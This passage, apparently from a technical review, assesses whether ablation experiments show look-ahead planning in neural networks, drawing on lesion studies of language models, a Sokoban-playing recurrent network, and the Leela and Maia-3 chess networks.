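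Even a genuine double dissociation does not prove that each ability has its own part of the network. David Plaut showed this in *Double Dissociation Without Modularity* (1995) with a small network that pronounced written words by way of their meanings. Damage to the connections between spelling and meaning harmed abstract words more than concrete ones. Severe damage to the "clean-up" connections, which turn a rough meaning into an exact one, harmed concrete words more. Both sets of connections served both kinds of word, but concrete words had richer meanings in the network and relied more on the clean-up. Plaut also found that random lesions of the same size and location could have quite different effects, so a single lesion may be unrepresentative.

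In *Connectionist Modelling* (1995), John Bullinaria and Nick Chater were more sceptical of double dissociations without modules, arguing that some of those in small networks were artefacts of size. When they trained networks on regular patterns and exceptions, small networks sometimes showed both dissociations, but larger ones without separate modules lost the exceptions first. Today's networks are far larger, but ablating ten attention heads still removes only a few large parts, so chance differences between sets of heads still matter. A double dissociation does establish that the two ablations removed different things. Researchers testing for look-ahead need that result, but do not need to show that the network has a separate planning module.

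### Dissociations in language models

The largest recent test, *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (Han, Andreas and colleagues, 2026), found dissociations between several abilities. It covered 46 tasks in language and in formal, physical and social reasoning. For each task, the researchers found the most important 0.1% of neurons in each of six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters. They then replaced those neurons' activations with values from a slightly different input and tested the models on the other tasks.

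Accuracy fell by an average of 25.9% on other tasks in the same domain and 2.5% in other domains. Removing language neurons had the most selective effect, lowering accuracy by 20.4% on other language tasks and less than 0.5% elsewhere. Removing neurons important for social reasoning had smaller effects, 7.9% within their domain and 2.0% outside it. In each domain, removing its own neurons also lowered accuracy far more than removing another domain's, as the strong form of double dissociation requires.

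Difficulty is an unlikely explanation, because the intact models' average accuracy was similar across domains, from 81% to 85%. Replacing the neurons' activations with means or zeros gave similar results. Tasks in one domain also share vocabulary, but Han and colleagues found that similar wording did not fully explain the overlap in neurons. But their domains are broad. Look-ahead and comparison decisions in chess use the same board and pieces, so they may share many more components than grammar and physical reasoning do.

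Often a dissociation appears in only one direction. In *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models* (2025), disabling components for facts about countries left accuracy on most other tasks nearly perfect, but disabling components for changing verb forms lowered accuracy on every task, to as low as 62 to 73%. The verb components are necessary for changing verb forms, but the model also uses them for the other tasks.

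One network can contain both shared and specialised parts. Cui, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment*, used language models to predict brain activity in people listening to a story in English, Chinese or French. Removing weights that mattered for one language mainly weakened predictions for native speakers of that language. Removing a small set of weights that mattered for all three weakened predictions in every group, by 60% overall. In one model, it also raised perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, from under 7 to nearly 3.8 million. That model could barely process language, so the drop in its brain predictions is little evidence about the loss of any particular ability.

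Counting shared components can lead to a different conclusion than ablating them. *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025) compared the components used for grammar with those used for tasks such as reasoning. The sets for different grammar tasks did not overlap especially strongly, but the researchers found evidence of a dissociation when they tested how well the components for one task could perform another. For look-ahead, too, a lack of overlap between two sets of heads is weaker evidence than their effects on performance.

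Both ablations also have to be made in the same network. In *How Do You Act?*, Meyes, Schneider and Meisen (2020) silenced between 5% and 90% of the neurons in one layer of networks that control simple machines. Silencing up to half of the first layer generally did not affect balancing a pole on a cart, but it steadily harmed swinging up a pendulum. In the second layer, small ablations badly harmed the cart task, while the pendulum task tolerated the loss of a third of the neurons. The researchers had trained a separate network for each task, so this apparent double dissociation may reflect a difference between the networks rather than between two abilities in one of them.

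### Two kinds of aphasia

Aphasia, the loss of language after brain damage, has several types. People with Broca's aphasia speak in short, effortful phrases with broken grammar, while people with Wernicke's aphasia speak fluently but make little sense. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Component-Level Lesioning of Language Models Reveals Clinically Aligned Aphasia Phenotypes*, tried to produce these two types separately in two language models.

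OLMo is a dense model, which uses all its components for every piece of text. OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model with 16 layers. Each layer has 64 small subnetworks, called experts, and routes each piece of text to eight of them. Wang's team trained copies of both models on speech from people with each type of aphasia and noted which components the training relied on most. They then disrupted up to 2% of those components in the original models and gave the disrupted models a text version of a clinical language test.

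Disrupting the chosen components lowered the score more than disrupting the same number of random ones. In the dense model, the Broca and Wernicke ablations soon had almost the same effect. In the mixture-of-experts model, the Wernicke ablation lowered the score faster than the Broca ablation, and the gap was still widening at 2%. Wang and colleagues conclude that the two deficits are easier to separate in a mixture-of-experts model, perhaps because it divides its work among experts.

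But both curves plot the same overall score, so the gap between them shows only that one ablation did more damage than the other. A double dissociation would require each ablation to harm a different ability. A single critical expert could also account for the gap, since 2% of the model's 1,024 experts is only about 20. The researchers give examples in which the two ablations produced different kinds of answers, but a fair test would score grammar and meaning separately after each ablation, on many prompts.

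*Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) gives further reason for caution. For each of 11 models, the researchers searched for sets of attention heads whose removal made the model's answer to one prompt resemble a chosen type of aphasia. When they found both a Broca set and a Wernicke set for the same model and prompt, the two sets shared a median of 54% of the smaller set's heads. On new prompts, the chosen type appeared in only 1 of 184 answers, but general damage remained. The median number of correct answers on 15 short questions fell from 8.5 to 4.

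The search found heads that produced the right kind of failure on one prompt, but those heads had no stable role in grammar or meaning. A search for look-ahead heads could fail in the same way, so a dissociation counts only if it appears on positions that the search didn't use.

### A double dissociation for look-ahead

A double dissociation for look-ahead requires a second ablation that harms comparison decisions but spares look-ahead decisions. This may be impossible in many tasks. In graph search, for example, a network must find edges both to choose between branches and to follow a path that has no branches, so if it can no longer find edges, it will fail at both.

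Saldaña Ulloa ran into a strict version of this problem when looking for words that a model could produce but not recognise. No word that the model handles as a single unit can fit this description, because to produce it the model must rank it above every alternative, including the wrong form in the recognition test.

Researchers therefore need comparison decisions that depend on an ability look-ahead does not use. In chess, they could use well-known opening positions in which the network plays a standard move from memory. Ablation A would disable heads that seem to carry information about later moves back to the present one, and ablation B would disable heads that seem to recall openings. Researchers would predict that A does more harm than B on sacrifice puzzles and less harm in the openings.

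For a fair test, researchers would choose both sets of heads on one group of positions and measure the losses on another, with puzzles and openings matched on the intact network's confidence. The pattern should hold with several replacement values and be stronger than in pairs of random sets that do similar total damage. Difficulty alone would then not explain A's effect, but researchers would still need the comparison with simple captures, because removing A might destroy piece information that remembered openings do not require.

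If no suitable ablation B exists, researchers can still use a damage-matched ablation to test whether A's effect is selective. The lack of a double dissociation would not be evidence against look-ahead, because working out later moves may require everything the network uses to judge the current position.

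## Applying the tests to a Sokoban network

Researchers have studied one Sokoban-playing network in unusual detail. They removed the parts that seem to hold its plans, edited those plans directly, and traced the weights that build them. Readers can therefore check the results of the removal against the other evidence about the same network.

### The network and its plans

The Sokoban levels in these studies have four boxes and four targets on a small grid. The player can push boxes but not pull them, so a box in a corner stays there, and one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (Guez, Mirza and colleagues, 2019) introduced a recurrent convolutional network for such puzzles, the Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC). The network learned from rewards for placing boxes and finishing levels, with no built-in game rules or search algorithm.

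The DRC(3,3) version has three layers of 32 channels each, 96 in all, and runs them all three times before each move. It receives the whole board as input at every move and keeps its channels' activations from one move to the next, so it can continue a computation it started earlier.

The first signs of planning came from the network's behaviour. Guez and colleagues made trained networks wait for up to ten steps before their first move. The networks then solved about 5% more of the medium-difficulty levels, while a simpler recurrent network without convolutions did not improve. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) trained their own DRC(3,3) and found a gain of 4.7 points from six extra steps. On the levels that the network needed those steps to solve, it pushed its first box onto a target about four moves too early without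 them.

*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* gives better evidence of how such a network uses the extra time. It reports tests of a separately trained DRC(3,3) on levels where one box stands next to a target at the mouth of a corridor, and another box and target lie at the far end. Pushing the first box straight onto its target blocks the corridor for good. The network needed more time when the reason to avoid this push was further away. With corridors 2 squares long, it solved at least half of the 80 levels without waiting. It needed two extra steps to solve half of them with 10 squares, and three with 14.

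The same researchers trained linear probes to predict the direction in which a box would next leave each square from the activations at that square. To test whether the network uses this information, they built 200 levels in which one box had a short and a long route to its target. They added vectors to the activations that marked the short route as unused and the first push of the long route as planned. With the edit in the last layer, the network solved the level by the long route 80.6% of the time, compared with 4.1% for random vectors of similar size. In the first layer, the rates were 56.2% and 31.5%. Because the edit included the first push, these rates do not show how much the later squares contributed.

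### Removing what the channels remember

In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque and colleagues showed that single channels hold the plan, so it can be found without probes. They classified 59 of the 96 channels by eye as path channels, which mark the squares where a later move in a particular direction will start. Of these, 20 are for future box moves, 10 are for the player's own moves and 29 combine several directions. Among the remaining channels, 8 hold the next move, 8 mark targets, boxes or the player, and 21 have no clear meaning.

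To test this classification, they removed the chosen channels' memory in two steps:

1. They set the channel's earlier value to zero.
2. They recomputed its activation from the previous observation only, leaving the other channels as they were.

After the ablation, the channel can pass on only what the network works out in a single step. If the network had needed four moves to work out that a box should go right from a certain square, the channel now holds only as much of that plan as the network can rebuild in one step.

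| Channels without memory | Number | Fall in solve rate | Medium levels still solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | | 76.6% |
| All path channels | 59 | 57.6% | about 32% |
| Random subset of the path channels | 37 | 41.3% | about 45% |
| All non-path channels | 37 | 10.5% | about 69% |

The falls are almost certainly percentages of the intact network's solve rate, since the same appendix gives a fall of 100% for a version that solved no levels. The last column is based on that reading. Removing the path channels lowered the solve rate by about 44 percentage points, and removing the non-path channels lowered it by about 8.

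### What the control rules out

Removing the path group might do more harm simply because it contains more channels than the non-path group. The random subset rules this out, because removing only 37 path channels still caused a fall of 41.3%, compared with 10.5% for the 37 non-path channels.

A difference in layer is also an unlikely explanation, because both path and non-path channels are spread almost evenly across the three layers. The layers contain 19, 20 and 20 path channels and 13, 12 and 12 non-path channels, according to the published channel list.

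Taufeeque and colleagues drew the 37 random channels from the path channels, not from all 96. Their control therefore compares path and non-path channels at equal size. It does not show how the full path group ranks among random sets, as a size-matched random ablation would. The path group would probably stand out much less in that test. A random 59 of the 96 channels would include about 36 path channels on average, and removing the memory of 37 path channels reduced performance by 41.3%. The path group's 57.6% reduction would have to stand out from reductions of about that size. When the targets make up most of a network, random sets contain many of them, so it is reasonable to compare targets and non-targets directly.

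The comparison depends on how the researchers sorted the channels. They describe the 21 channels without a clear meaning as "not very useful", and these make up more than half of the non-path group. If usefulness influenced the sorting, removing that group would cause a smaller loss partly because of how it was chosen. They also report only one figure for random path subsets, so the variation between subsets is unknown. Still, the gap between 41.3% and 10.5% is large compared with the reported uncertainties of about 2 points each.

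### Levels, comparison decisions and replacement values

The ablation results cover only medium levels. The paper and its appendices do not break these results down by difficulty or include comparison decisions, so the results do not show whether the loss is selective or general. Neither the paper nor its appendices include a damage-matched ablation.

This gap is more serious because solve rates magnify small errors. The median solution in the network's training levels takes 30 moves. If each move succeeded or failed independently, lowering the success rate per move from 99.1% to 96.3% would lower the solve rate from 76.6% to about 32%. A slight general disturbance could therefore produce a drop as large as the one the path ablation caused.

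To create the medium levels, Guez and colleagues trained a smaller DRC, with one layer that runs once per move, and reset its memory at every step. They kept the levels that it failed to solve in ten attempts. Because a small network without memory failed to solve these levels, removing a larger network's memory is likely to lower its performance on them, whatever the memory contains.

The ablation study could have used the easy levels for comparison. The same memoryless network solved about 95% of them, and the intact DRC(3,3) solves 99.3%. If DRC(3,3) still solved nearly all of them without its path memory, a general breakdown would be less plausible. But this would compare levels that need memory with levels that don't, and a network without memory can still look ahead within a single move.

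The corridor levels would make a better test set because they vary how far ahead the network has to look. Removing the box and target at the far end also gives a comparison decision on almost the same board, where pushing the first box straight onto its target is correct. Researchers could score just that push decision instead of the whole solution, and match the two kinds of decision on the intact network's confidence.

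Taufeeque and colleagues used only one kind of replacement value for the path channels, a recomputed activation. This is sensible because it resembles what the network produces early in a level. The combination of replaced and intact channels may still be unusual for the network, because the replaced channels look as they do at the start of a level while the others carry information from many moves.

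They did use means elsewhere. Each layer keeps two stores, the cell state and the hidden state. Replacing the cell state with its mean at the start of every move lowered the solve rate by 21.3%, and doing the same to the hidden state left the network unable to solve any level. The hidden-state ablation replaced the path channels together with the other 37 channels, so it cannot show whether the path channels would still stand out under mean replacement.

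### Planning or remembering a plan

An ablation that removes only what channels carry over from earlier moves must do more harm to channels with a long memory. Taufeeque and colleagues describe the non-path channels as holding mainly short-term information, which the network can quickly recompute from the board. Such a channel may be essential at every move and still be almost unaffected by this ablation. One non-path channel, which responds to boxes and targets, is probably an example. In their notes on individual channels, they call it very important because ablating it changed 18 of 20 levels. Yet removing the memory of all 37 non-path channels lowered the solve rate by only 10.5%.

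Part of the gap between the two groups therefore comes from the method. That part would probably appear whenever researchers separate channels that store something useful for many moves from channels that do not.

The result is still informative because the player can always see the whole board. The network does not have to remember where anything is, so the main thing worth carrying over is the result of earlier computation, most obviously a plan. The ablation also leaves the current observation intact, so this drop is unlikely to come from a loss of basic information about the board, as many other drops could.

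But a network that has lost its stored plan may still be able to make one. The ablation cannot change the first move of a level, however much look-ahead that move requires, because the network has nothing stored from earlier moves. On every later move, the network still runs its three layers three times and can begin a new plan.

A network can plan in Sokoban without remembering its plan between moves. In the 2024 study, Taufeeque and colleagues also trained a ResNet, a convolutional network that keeps nothing between moves. It solved 59.4% of medium levels, and a probe read its future box moves about as accurately as the DRC's. It seems to work out a long plan from scratch before every move. The ResNet has more than twice as many parameters as the DRC and learned to play without memory, so we should not expect an ablated DRC to match it.

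The DRC's 44-point loss could therefore have two causes. The network may have finished plans and then lost them, which would be a memory deficit. Or it may never have finished them because it had to start again at each move. That would be closer to a loss of look-ahead, since the network could no longer build long plans over several moves.

Researchers could tell these apart by removing the path memory once, after the network has formed a correct plan, and then letting it wait a few steps. If it recovers, it had lost only the stored plan. Recovery seems plausible, because when Taufeeque and colleagues stopped forcing a poor plan on the network, it usually formed a better one. Researchers could also keep the ablation in place while the network waits before its first move. If the network needs path memory to grow a plan, waiting should no longer help, and it should fail on 14-square corridors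 even after three extra steps.

Another experiment would remove the memory of the long-term path channels alone. Of the 30 box and player channels, 8 are labeled long-term. These predict moves roughly 10 to 50 steps ahead, while the short-term ones cover about the next 10. When two boxes will pass through the same square in different directions, a long-term channel stores the second push until the first has happened, and a short-term channel then takes it over. Removing the long-term memory should therefore do the most harm on levels with such crossings. General damage would not harm those levels more than equally hard levels without crossings.

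### Editing the plan

The other evidence about this network covers what it does after a change as well as how much worse it plays. Taufeeque and colleagues edited channels at 10,000 moves to make the network choose a different action. They counted an edit as successful if it could produce any of the alternative actions they tried.

| Edited channels | Success |
|---|---|
| Next move, marked on every square | 99.7% |
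| Next move, marked at the player's square | 98.9% |
| Box and player path channels together | 88.1% |
| Box path channels | 86.3% |
| Player path channels | 53.2% |

For comparison, edits based on the 2024 probes succeeded 82.5% of the time for box moves and 20.7% for player moves. The channel labels are therefore at least as good a guide to the network's behaviour as the probes. Player channels score lower partly because they matter only when the player is not pushing a box.

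The highest scores, which come from the next-move channels, are the weakest evidence of look-ahead. These channels come just before the output, so changing them would redirect any network, whether it planned or not. They also belong to the non-path group, whose memory the network hardly needed, so success at redirecting an action evidently measures something different from the harm caused by removing memory. The box channels are more relevant because they represent pushes the network has yet to make, but changing the next action by editing them does not show that a later push influenced an earlier one.

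### How the weights build and prune a plan

The weights between path channels show how a later step can do this. A kernel is a small grid of weights that the network applies at every square. If the box-right channel is active at one square, a forward kernel activates the same channel one square further right, where the box would be after the push. A backward kernel does the reverse, starting from the target. In a simplified example with a box B and a target T, the plan grows from both ends:

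```
first     B  →  .  .  .  →  T
next      B  →  →  .  →  →  T
then      B  →  →  →  →  →  T
```

Other kernels pass activation from one direction's channel to another's, which lets the plan turn. Their weights are smaller, so the plan normally continues straight until something blocks it. Targets and walls add negative values that stop the plan from growing.

The same kernels also remove bad plans. In one 20×20 level, a plan growing backwards from the target reached a wall. The activation there became strongly negative, and the kernels carried the negative value back along the path until the plan faded and another route could grow. When Taufeeque and colleagues made the negative values at the wall positive, the network kept trying to connect its plan through the wall.

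They repeated this test on cases from 512 levels in which a planned square next to a negative one had lost more than half its activation. Making the negative value positive prevented the loss in 85.1% of cases for long-term channels and 48.9% for short-term channels. The short-term figure may be lower because negative values in those channels have other uses, such as choosing between directions. The long-term result is strong evidence that information about an obstacle spreads back along the plan. General damage would not explain this result, because the edit preserved a particular bad plan instead of disrupting plans at random.

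The original network solves a family of zigzag levels up to 15×15 but fails on larger ones, where the plan's activation fades before it reaches its destination. Strengthening the kernels by multiplying the weights that update the hidden state by 1.2 allowed the network to solve these levels up to 25×25. This improvement on longer plans is hard to explain as damage. However, it can't be attributed to the path channels alone, because the change also affected the other channels, and strengthening only the path channels' kernels did not work as well.

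### Removing the competition between plans

Short-term path channels for different directions inhibit one another at each square, so the strongest direction suppresses the rest. Removing this inhibition should leave the network unable to settle on one of two equally good plans. In the same study, Taufeeque and colleagues built a level in which a box could reach its target equally well by going down and then right, or right and then down. In the intact network, both plans began with similar activations, and the slightly stronger one soon eliminated the other. When they set the kernels between the box-down and box-right channels to zero, both plans stayed active.

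This result is more informative than a similar-sized drop in performance, because the plans survived and only the choice between them failed. The demonstration uses one specially built level, so it shows how the mechanism can work but not how often the network relies on it.

Choosing between two plans in this way may not amount to search, which requires comparing how good their outcomes are. In another constructed case, the researchers started the network with two partly built plans, one 13 squares long and one 7, each two squares short of the target. The network chose the longer one. When they left the longer plan three squares short, the network chose the shorter one. It seems to favour whichever plan connects to the target first, usually the shorter one. In the 2024 study, Taufeeque and colleagues also looked for a value attached to each plan and found none. They concluded, with low confidence,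 that the network does not search explicitly.

### Other training runs

The main analysis covers one trained network, so some of its structure could be accidental. Taufeeque and colleagues therefore examined four more networks with the same design but different random starting weights. They labelled channels automatically by how well each one predicted future moves, and found between 28 and 36 planning channels per network, including 2 to 5 long-term ones. These counts are approximate. On the original network, the same method recovered the hand-labelled box and player channels with an F1 score of 73.7%, a measure that penalises both missed channels and false alarms.

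All four networks had kernels that extend plans forwards and backwards, and most showed the same pattern of inhibition between directions. This way of representing and building plans is therefore unlikely to be specific to one training run. The replication did not include the path-channel ablation, so the falls of 57.6%, 41.3% and 10.5% were measured in only one network.

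## Applying the tests to a chess network

Solve rates in Sokoban magnify small errors. The chess study by Jenner and colleagues avoids this problem by scoring a single decision, the first move of a puzzle. Its ablations are also much smaller, in one case a single number. But all its test positions probably require look-ahead, which limits what the ablations can show.

### The Leela network and its puzzles

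Leela normally plays with a search program that tries out lines of play. Jenner and colleagues studied the network without the search program. The network has 109 million parameters. It processes a position once and gives every legal move a probability. A slightly smaller version playing without search has reached a rating above 2600 on the website Lichess, far above most amateurs.

The network scores a move using only its final activations on the square the piece leaves and the square where it lands. Information on any other square can affect the score only if attention heads carry it to one of these two.

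Jenner and colleagues count each player's turn as a move. In the knight sacrifice, the first-move square is therefore g6, where the knight lands, and the third-move square is h4, where the rook gives checkmate. If Leela looks ahead, information about h4 should reach g6 before the network scores the knight's move.

The researchers started from 900,000 Lichess puzzles and kept those that met three conditions:

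- A network with only 390,000 parameters gave each of the player's moves a probability of at most 10%.
- Leela gave each of these moves at least 50%.
- The small network gave the opponent's reply at least 50%, so there was one clear third move to look for.

About 22,500 puzzles remained, or 2.5%. According to the paper, the team set the thresholds by inspecting a few puzzles and did not tune them on the results. In a post about the project, however, Jenner and colleagues write that early results on unfiltered puzzles were noisy and often small, and became cleaner once the team discarded puzzles that a weak network could solve. This fits the idea that the filter selects for look-ahead, but it also means that the published effects describe a narrow set of positions, chosen partly because effects were easier to see there.

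### Cutting one attention entry

To find where Leela keeps information about the third move, Jenner and colleagues used activation patching with slightly edited boards. Patching the third-move square at layer 10 lowered the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability from 50% to 13%. As a much stricter control than a random square, they took the largest effect in each puzzle among the 61 squares other than the third-move, first-move and edited squares. Those effects averaged only 0.55.

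They then patched the 360 attention heads one at a time. Head 12 of layer 12 (L12H12) had by far the largest average effect. In 29.8% of puzzles, the largest of its 4,096 entries was the one that carries information from the third-move square to the first-move square. Setting this entry to zero lowered the log odds of the correct move by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles, enough to reduce a 50% probability to 18% or less. Setting the other 4,095 entries to zero together had a much smaller effect.

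The contrast between 1 entry and 4,095 is less extreme than it sounds. Each square takes in information through 64 weights that add up to 1, so most of them must be small, and zeroing a small weight changes little. Only 127 of the other 4,095 entries lead to either of the two squares that determine the move's score. The rest carry information to other squares, and it has only two more layers to reach those two.

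The control is still informative because it removes those 127 entries too, so the harm depends on where the information comes from and not only on where it goes. The control does not match the entry's weight, so a fairer comparison would cut another entry of equal weight that leads to the first-move square. Jenner told Filan that completely disabling a random other head also had a very small effect, but such a head may send little to that square.

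The choice of zero as the replacement value is less of a concern here than in many ablations, because attention entries are often close to zero anyway. Cutting a large entry makes the remaining weights add up to less than 1 unless researchers rescale them, whereas in the intact network the weights always add up to 1. But the control that cut 4,095 entries changed the sums for all 64 squares and still did less harm.

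The effect is also uneven, since in almost 90% of puzzles it may have been smaller than 1.5.

### Blocking the consequences of the third move

The second ablation concerns what happens after the third move. Some of Leela's heads have attention patterns that resemble the legal moves of one kind of piece. Jenner and colleagues identified 22 knight heads, 27 bishop heads and 29 rook heads by inspecting examples, and these are spread fairly evenly over the layers. If a rook will land on h4, the rook heads could carry information from h4 to the squares the rook would attack from there.

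In each puzzle, the researchers chose the heads for the piece that makes the third move. They then zeroed every entry that carries information out of the third-move square, except the one leading back to the square the piece comes from. This blocks the move's consequences but still lets the network represent the move itself. For a rook, the ablation removes 29 × 63 = 1,827 entries. They used only puzzles whose solution continues past the third move, so that the move would have consequences to work out.

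| Ablation | What stays the same as in the target ablation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Heads for the moving piece, third-move square | | Log odds fall by at least 1.5 in 60% of puzzles |
| Heads for other pieces, third-move square | Square, type of component, roughly the number and layers | Little effect |
| Heads for the moving piece, random square | Heads, layers and number of entries | Little effect |

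These controls match the target ablation more closely than most controls do, and both use the same replacement value. The first makes it unlikely that any loss of information from the third-move square would do the same harm. The second makes it unlikely that the network depends on the piece heads in general.

The random square is the weaker of the two controls, because many squares on a chessboard are empty and far from the action. The third-move square is often next to the enemy king or occupied by a piece that the player will capture, and it could matter for either reason. A better control would be a square that the same piece could reach and that is just as close to the king. The patching experiment partly makes up for this, since the third-move square had a larger effect there than the most important of 61 others.

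Neither control addresses the choice of puzzles. In every position, the correct move probably depended on a later one, so the researchers could not see how the same ablations affect simpler decisions. Jenner and colleagues acknowledge that the piece heads probably serve many functions unrelated to look-ahead. If blocking a rook's lines from its next square also made Leela miss simple captures, the 60% would be weaker evidence of lost look-ahead.

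The team also repeated the experiments on Leela's estimate of its chance of winning, with similar results. Disabling L12H12 lowered the estimated log odds of a win by 0.49. The estimate and the move come from the same 15 layers, so the results are not independent evidence, but they show that the loss extends beyond the final step of choosing a move.

### Captured pieces and the pattern of squares

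In most of the filtered puzzles, the opponent's reply lands on the first-move square. Jenner and colleagues analysed the remaining 17%, roughly 3,800 puzzles, separately. Blocking the piece heads had a similar but weaker effect on these puzzles. For L12H12 the result reversed, and removing the 4,095 control entries did more harm than removing the target entry.

The control did more harm in this subset than in the full set of puzzles, while every other ablation did less. Jenner and colleagues suggest that L12H12 may have a different function when the opponent does not capture on the first-move square. These puzzles passed the same filter as the others, so they should require look-ahead just as much. The main result for L12H12 therefore supports a claim about one family of tactics rather than look-ahead in general.

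Cruz divided the puzzles further by numbering the landing squares in order of first appearance. In a 112 puzzle, the first two moves land on the same square and the third lands on another.

| Pattern | Landing squares | Heads with a clear effect when patched |
|---|---|---|
| 112 | The reply lands on the first-move square, the third move elsewhere | L12H12, by 0.73 on average |
| 111 | All three moves land on one square | L11H10 and L11H13 |
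| 122 | The third move lands where the reply did | None |
| 123 | Three different squares | None |

The result of ablating L12H12 on a mixed set would thus depend on how many puzzles of each pattern the set contained. It would also depend on how many of the lines end in checkmate, because L12H12 has a larger role in those. Another head, L12H17, seems more active in longer lines that do not end in checkmate. Before treating a small drop as evidence against look-ahead, researchers would have to check which heads matter for the kind of position being tested.

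L12H12 also appears to carry information from the fifth move back to the first in some longer puzzles. Cruz found that it responds most when two successive moves land on the same square and the next lands on a different one, whether at the start of the line or later. This is some evidence for a general mechanism, since one head handles the same relation at different distances. But a head that responds to a pattern of captures might also respond when the later move is irrelevant to the decision. Cruz acknowledges that the results can't distinguish planning from sophisticated pattern matching.

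### Two good moves on one board

Another of Cruz's experiments comes closer to ruling out general damage. Cruz collected 609 puzzles with two good lines, where Leela gave the first move of each a probability of about one half. Patching the third-move square of either line often raised the odds of the other line's first move.

This resembles a double dissociation on a single board. Both first moves come from the same position and are about equally likely, so neither is much harder than the other. General damage might favour one of them, but to explain these results it would have to favour A or B depending on which future square the researchers patched. The effects were smaller than in puzzles with one solution and did not appear every time. They also separate one line of play from another rather than look-ahead from other abilities, so they cannot replace a test on comparison decisions.

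Jenner described a related experiment to Filan that used positions with two ways to start a checkmate. When the team interfered with only one, Leela's estimate of its winning chances stayed high. Interfering with both lowered the estimate by more than the two separate effects combined, as expected if either mate were enough to win. The team tried this on only a few positions and did not publish it.

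### Solutions that the final layer overrides

Leela can work out the right move and still not play it, as in the 8,648 puzzles collected by Sandmann and colleagues. A lower probability for the right move, which has so far counted as evidence that the ablation affected look-ahead, should therefore be interpreted with care. To find these puzzles, they switched off all processing after a given layer and read out the move the network would then choose. They kept only puzzles in which Leela gives each of the player's later moves more than 50% probability once the correct earlier moves have been played.

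They then repeated the tests of Jenner and colleagues on these puzzles. Cutting the target entry in L12H12 again lowered the log odds of the right move by more than 1.5 in over 10% of cases. In 61.6% of cases, it did more harm than cutting the other 4,095 entries. A probe predicted the landing square of the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in puzzles that Leela solves. None of these positions were in the original set, so they also test the head on positions that Jenner's team had not used to choose it.

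The right move still ranked first after the last attention step in 63.4% of the puzzles, so in those cases the feed-forward part of the final layer overrode it. The rejected solutions were mostly forcing moves, and 87.3% of the puzzles involved a sacrifice. Leela chose a quiet move instead in 68.3% of the puzzles.

An ablation could produce the same failure in a puzzle that Leela normally solves. In a made-up example, a sacrifice leads the safest alternative by 1 unit before the final layer, which normally takes 0.5 off sacrifices. If an ablation makes that layer take off 2 units instead, Leela will play the safe move. The puzzle then counts as a failure, and the log odds also fall by 1.5, even though the network still worked out the later moves.

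After the ablation, researchers can check for this by reading out the earlier layers and probing for the third move. If both still give the right answer, the failure came later. In one result of this kind, Sandmann and colleagues looked at puzzles where patching showed signs of look-ahead and the right move ranked first just before the final layer. Cutting the single entry in L12H12 removed that move from first place in 29.9% of these puzzles. This is better evidence about look-ahead than a wrong final answer, because it measures the harm before the override.

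The steering that recovered 71.7% of the 8,648 puzzles added a vector to the activations at layer 13, which made Leela give less weight to the opponent's threats. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the same steering raised the share solved from 88.6% to 92.4%, far more than random vectors did.

The recovery is strong evidence that Leela's late preferences matter. It is weaker evidence that steering uncovered solutions the network had already worked out, because with the same vector the network also solved 34.4% of the puzzles that no layer had solved before. Puzzle solutions often involve checks, captures and sacrifices, so a general push towards aggressive moves would solve some puzzles without look-ahead.

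A newer Leela network shows a similar conflict in an even simpler position. In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) describe a position where White has checkmate in one move. The network gave the mating move a probability of 28.8% and a pawn capture 35.8%. They traced the mating move's low probability partly to features that overstate how much one white pawn is needed for defense. A researcher who saw only the wrong move might conclude that the network could not look even one move ahead.

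### Deeper heads in a stronger player

Comparison moves change the interpretation of ablations in another chess network, Maia-3, which learned to imitate human players. It takes a skill rating as an input, so researchers can make it play like a beginner or an expert without changing any weights. Litman (2026), in *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer*, disabled each of the 128 heads in a version with 23 million parameters, at 19 ratings from 700 to 2500. For each rating, Litman calculated the average depth of the effects:

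depth = Σ ℓ·m(ℓ) / Σ m(ℓ)

Here ℓ is the layer, from 0 to 7, and m(ℓ) is the total change in a move's score when the heads in that layer are disabled one at a time. If layer 2 contributes 3 and layer 6 contributes 1, the depth is (6 + 6)/4 = 3. If layer 6's contribution then rises to 3, the depth becomes 4, although layer 2's contribution has not changed.

From the lowest rating to the highest, the depth for knight forks that attack king and queen rose by 0.88 layers, and the depth for forks by pawns, bishops and rooks rose by 0.52 to 0.55. These results alone don't establish that a stronger player uses deeper heads to look further ahead.

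But the depth rose for every kind of move Litman tried, including quiet moves that attack nothing. Even for blunders that leave a piece free to capture, it rose by 0.21 to 0.32 layers. Growing confidence can't explain the rise for blunders, because the network gave them less probability as the rating rose. Much of the shift therefore seems to be a general effect of skill.

To remove the effect of general damage, Litman took the shift for a puzzle's solution and subtracted the shift for the best other move in the same position.

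| Type of puzzle | Extra shift in layers | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Knight fork of king and queen | 0.513 | 0.480 to 0.546 |
| Mate in one | 0.154 | 0.112 to 0.196 |
| Mate in two | 0.098 | 0.053 to 0.143 |
| Mate in three | 0.115 | 0.062 to 0.164 |
| Sacrifice | 0.012 | −0.037 to 0.063 |

If the extra shift measured look-ahead, it should grow with the length of the mate. The shifts for the three mates do not differ clearly, and the largest shift is for a fork, which a network can recognise from the geometry of the board. Overlapping intervals don't prove the three mates' shifts are equal, and a network that imitates people may recognise many mates without following the moves. Still, a head's depth is a poor sign that it supports look-ahead.

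L5H2, one of the Maia-3 heads that gained the most importance for knight forks, has an attention pattern that follows the knight's move, much like Leela's knight heads. Litman interprets it as finding squares from which a knight could attack two pieces. A head like this can therefore matter a lot for a tactic that needs little look-ahead. Maia-3 is a different network, so this does not show that Leela uses its piece heads in the same way, but it makes the Leela study's lack of comparison decisions more important.

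### The dispute over learned search

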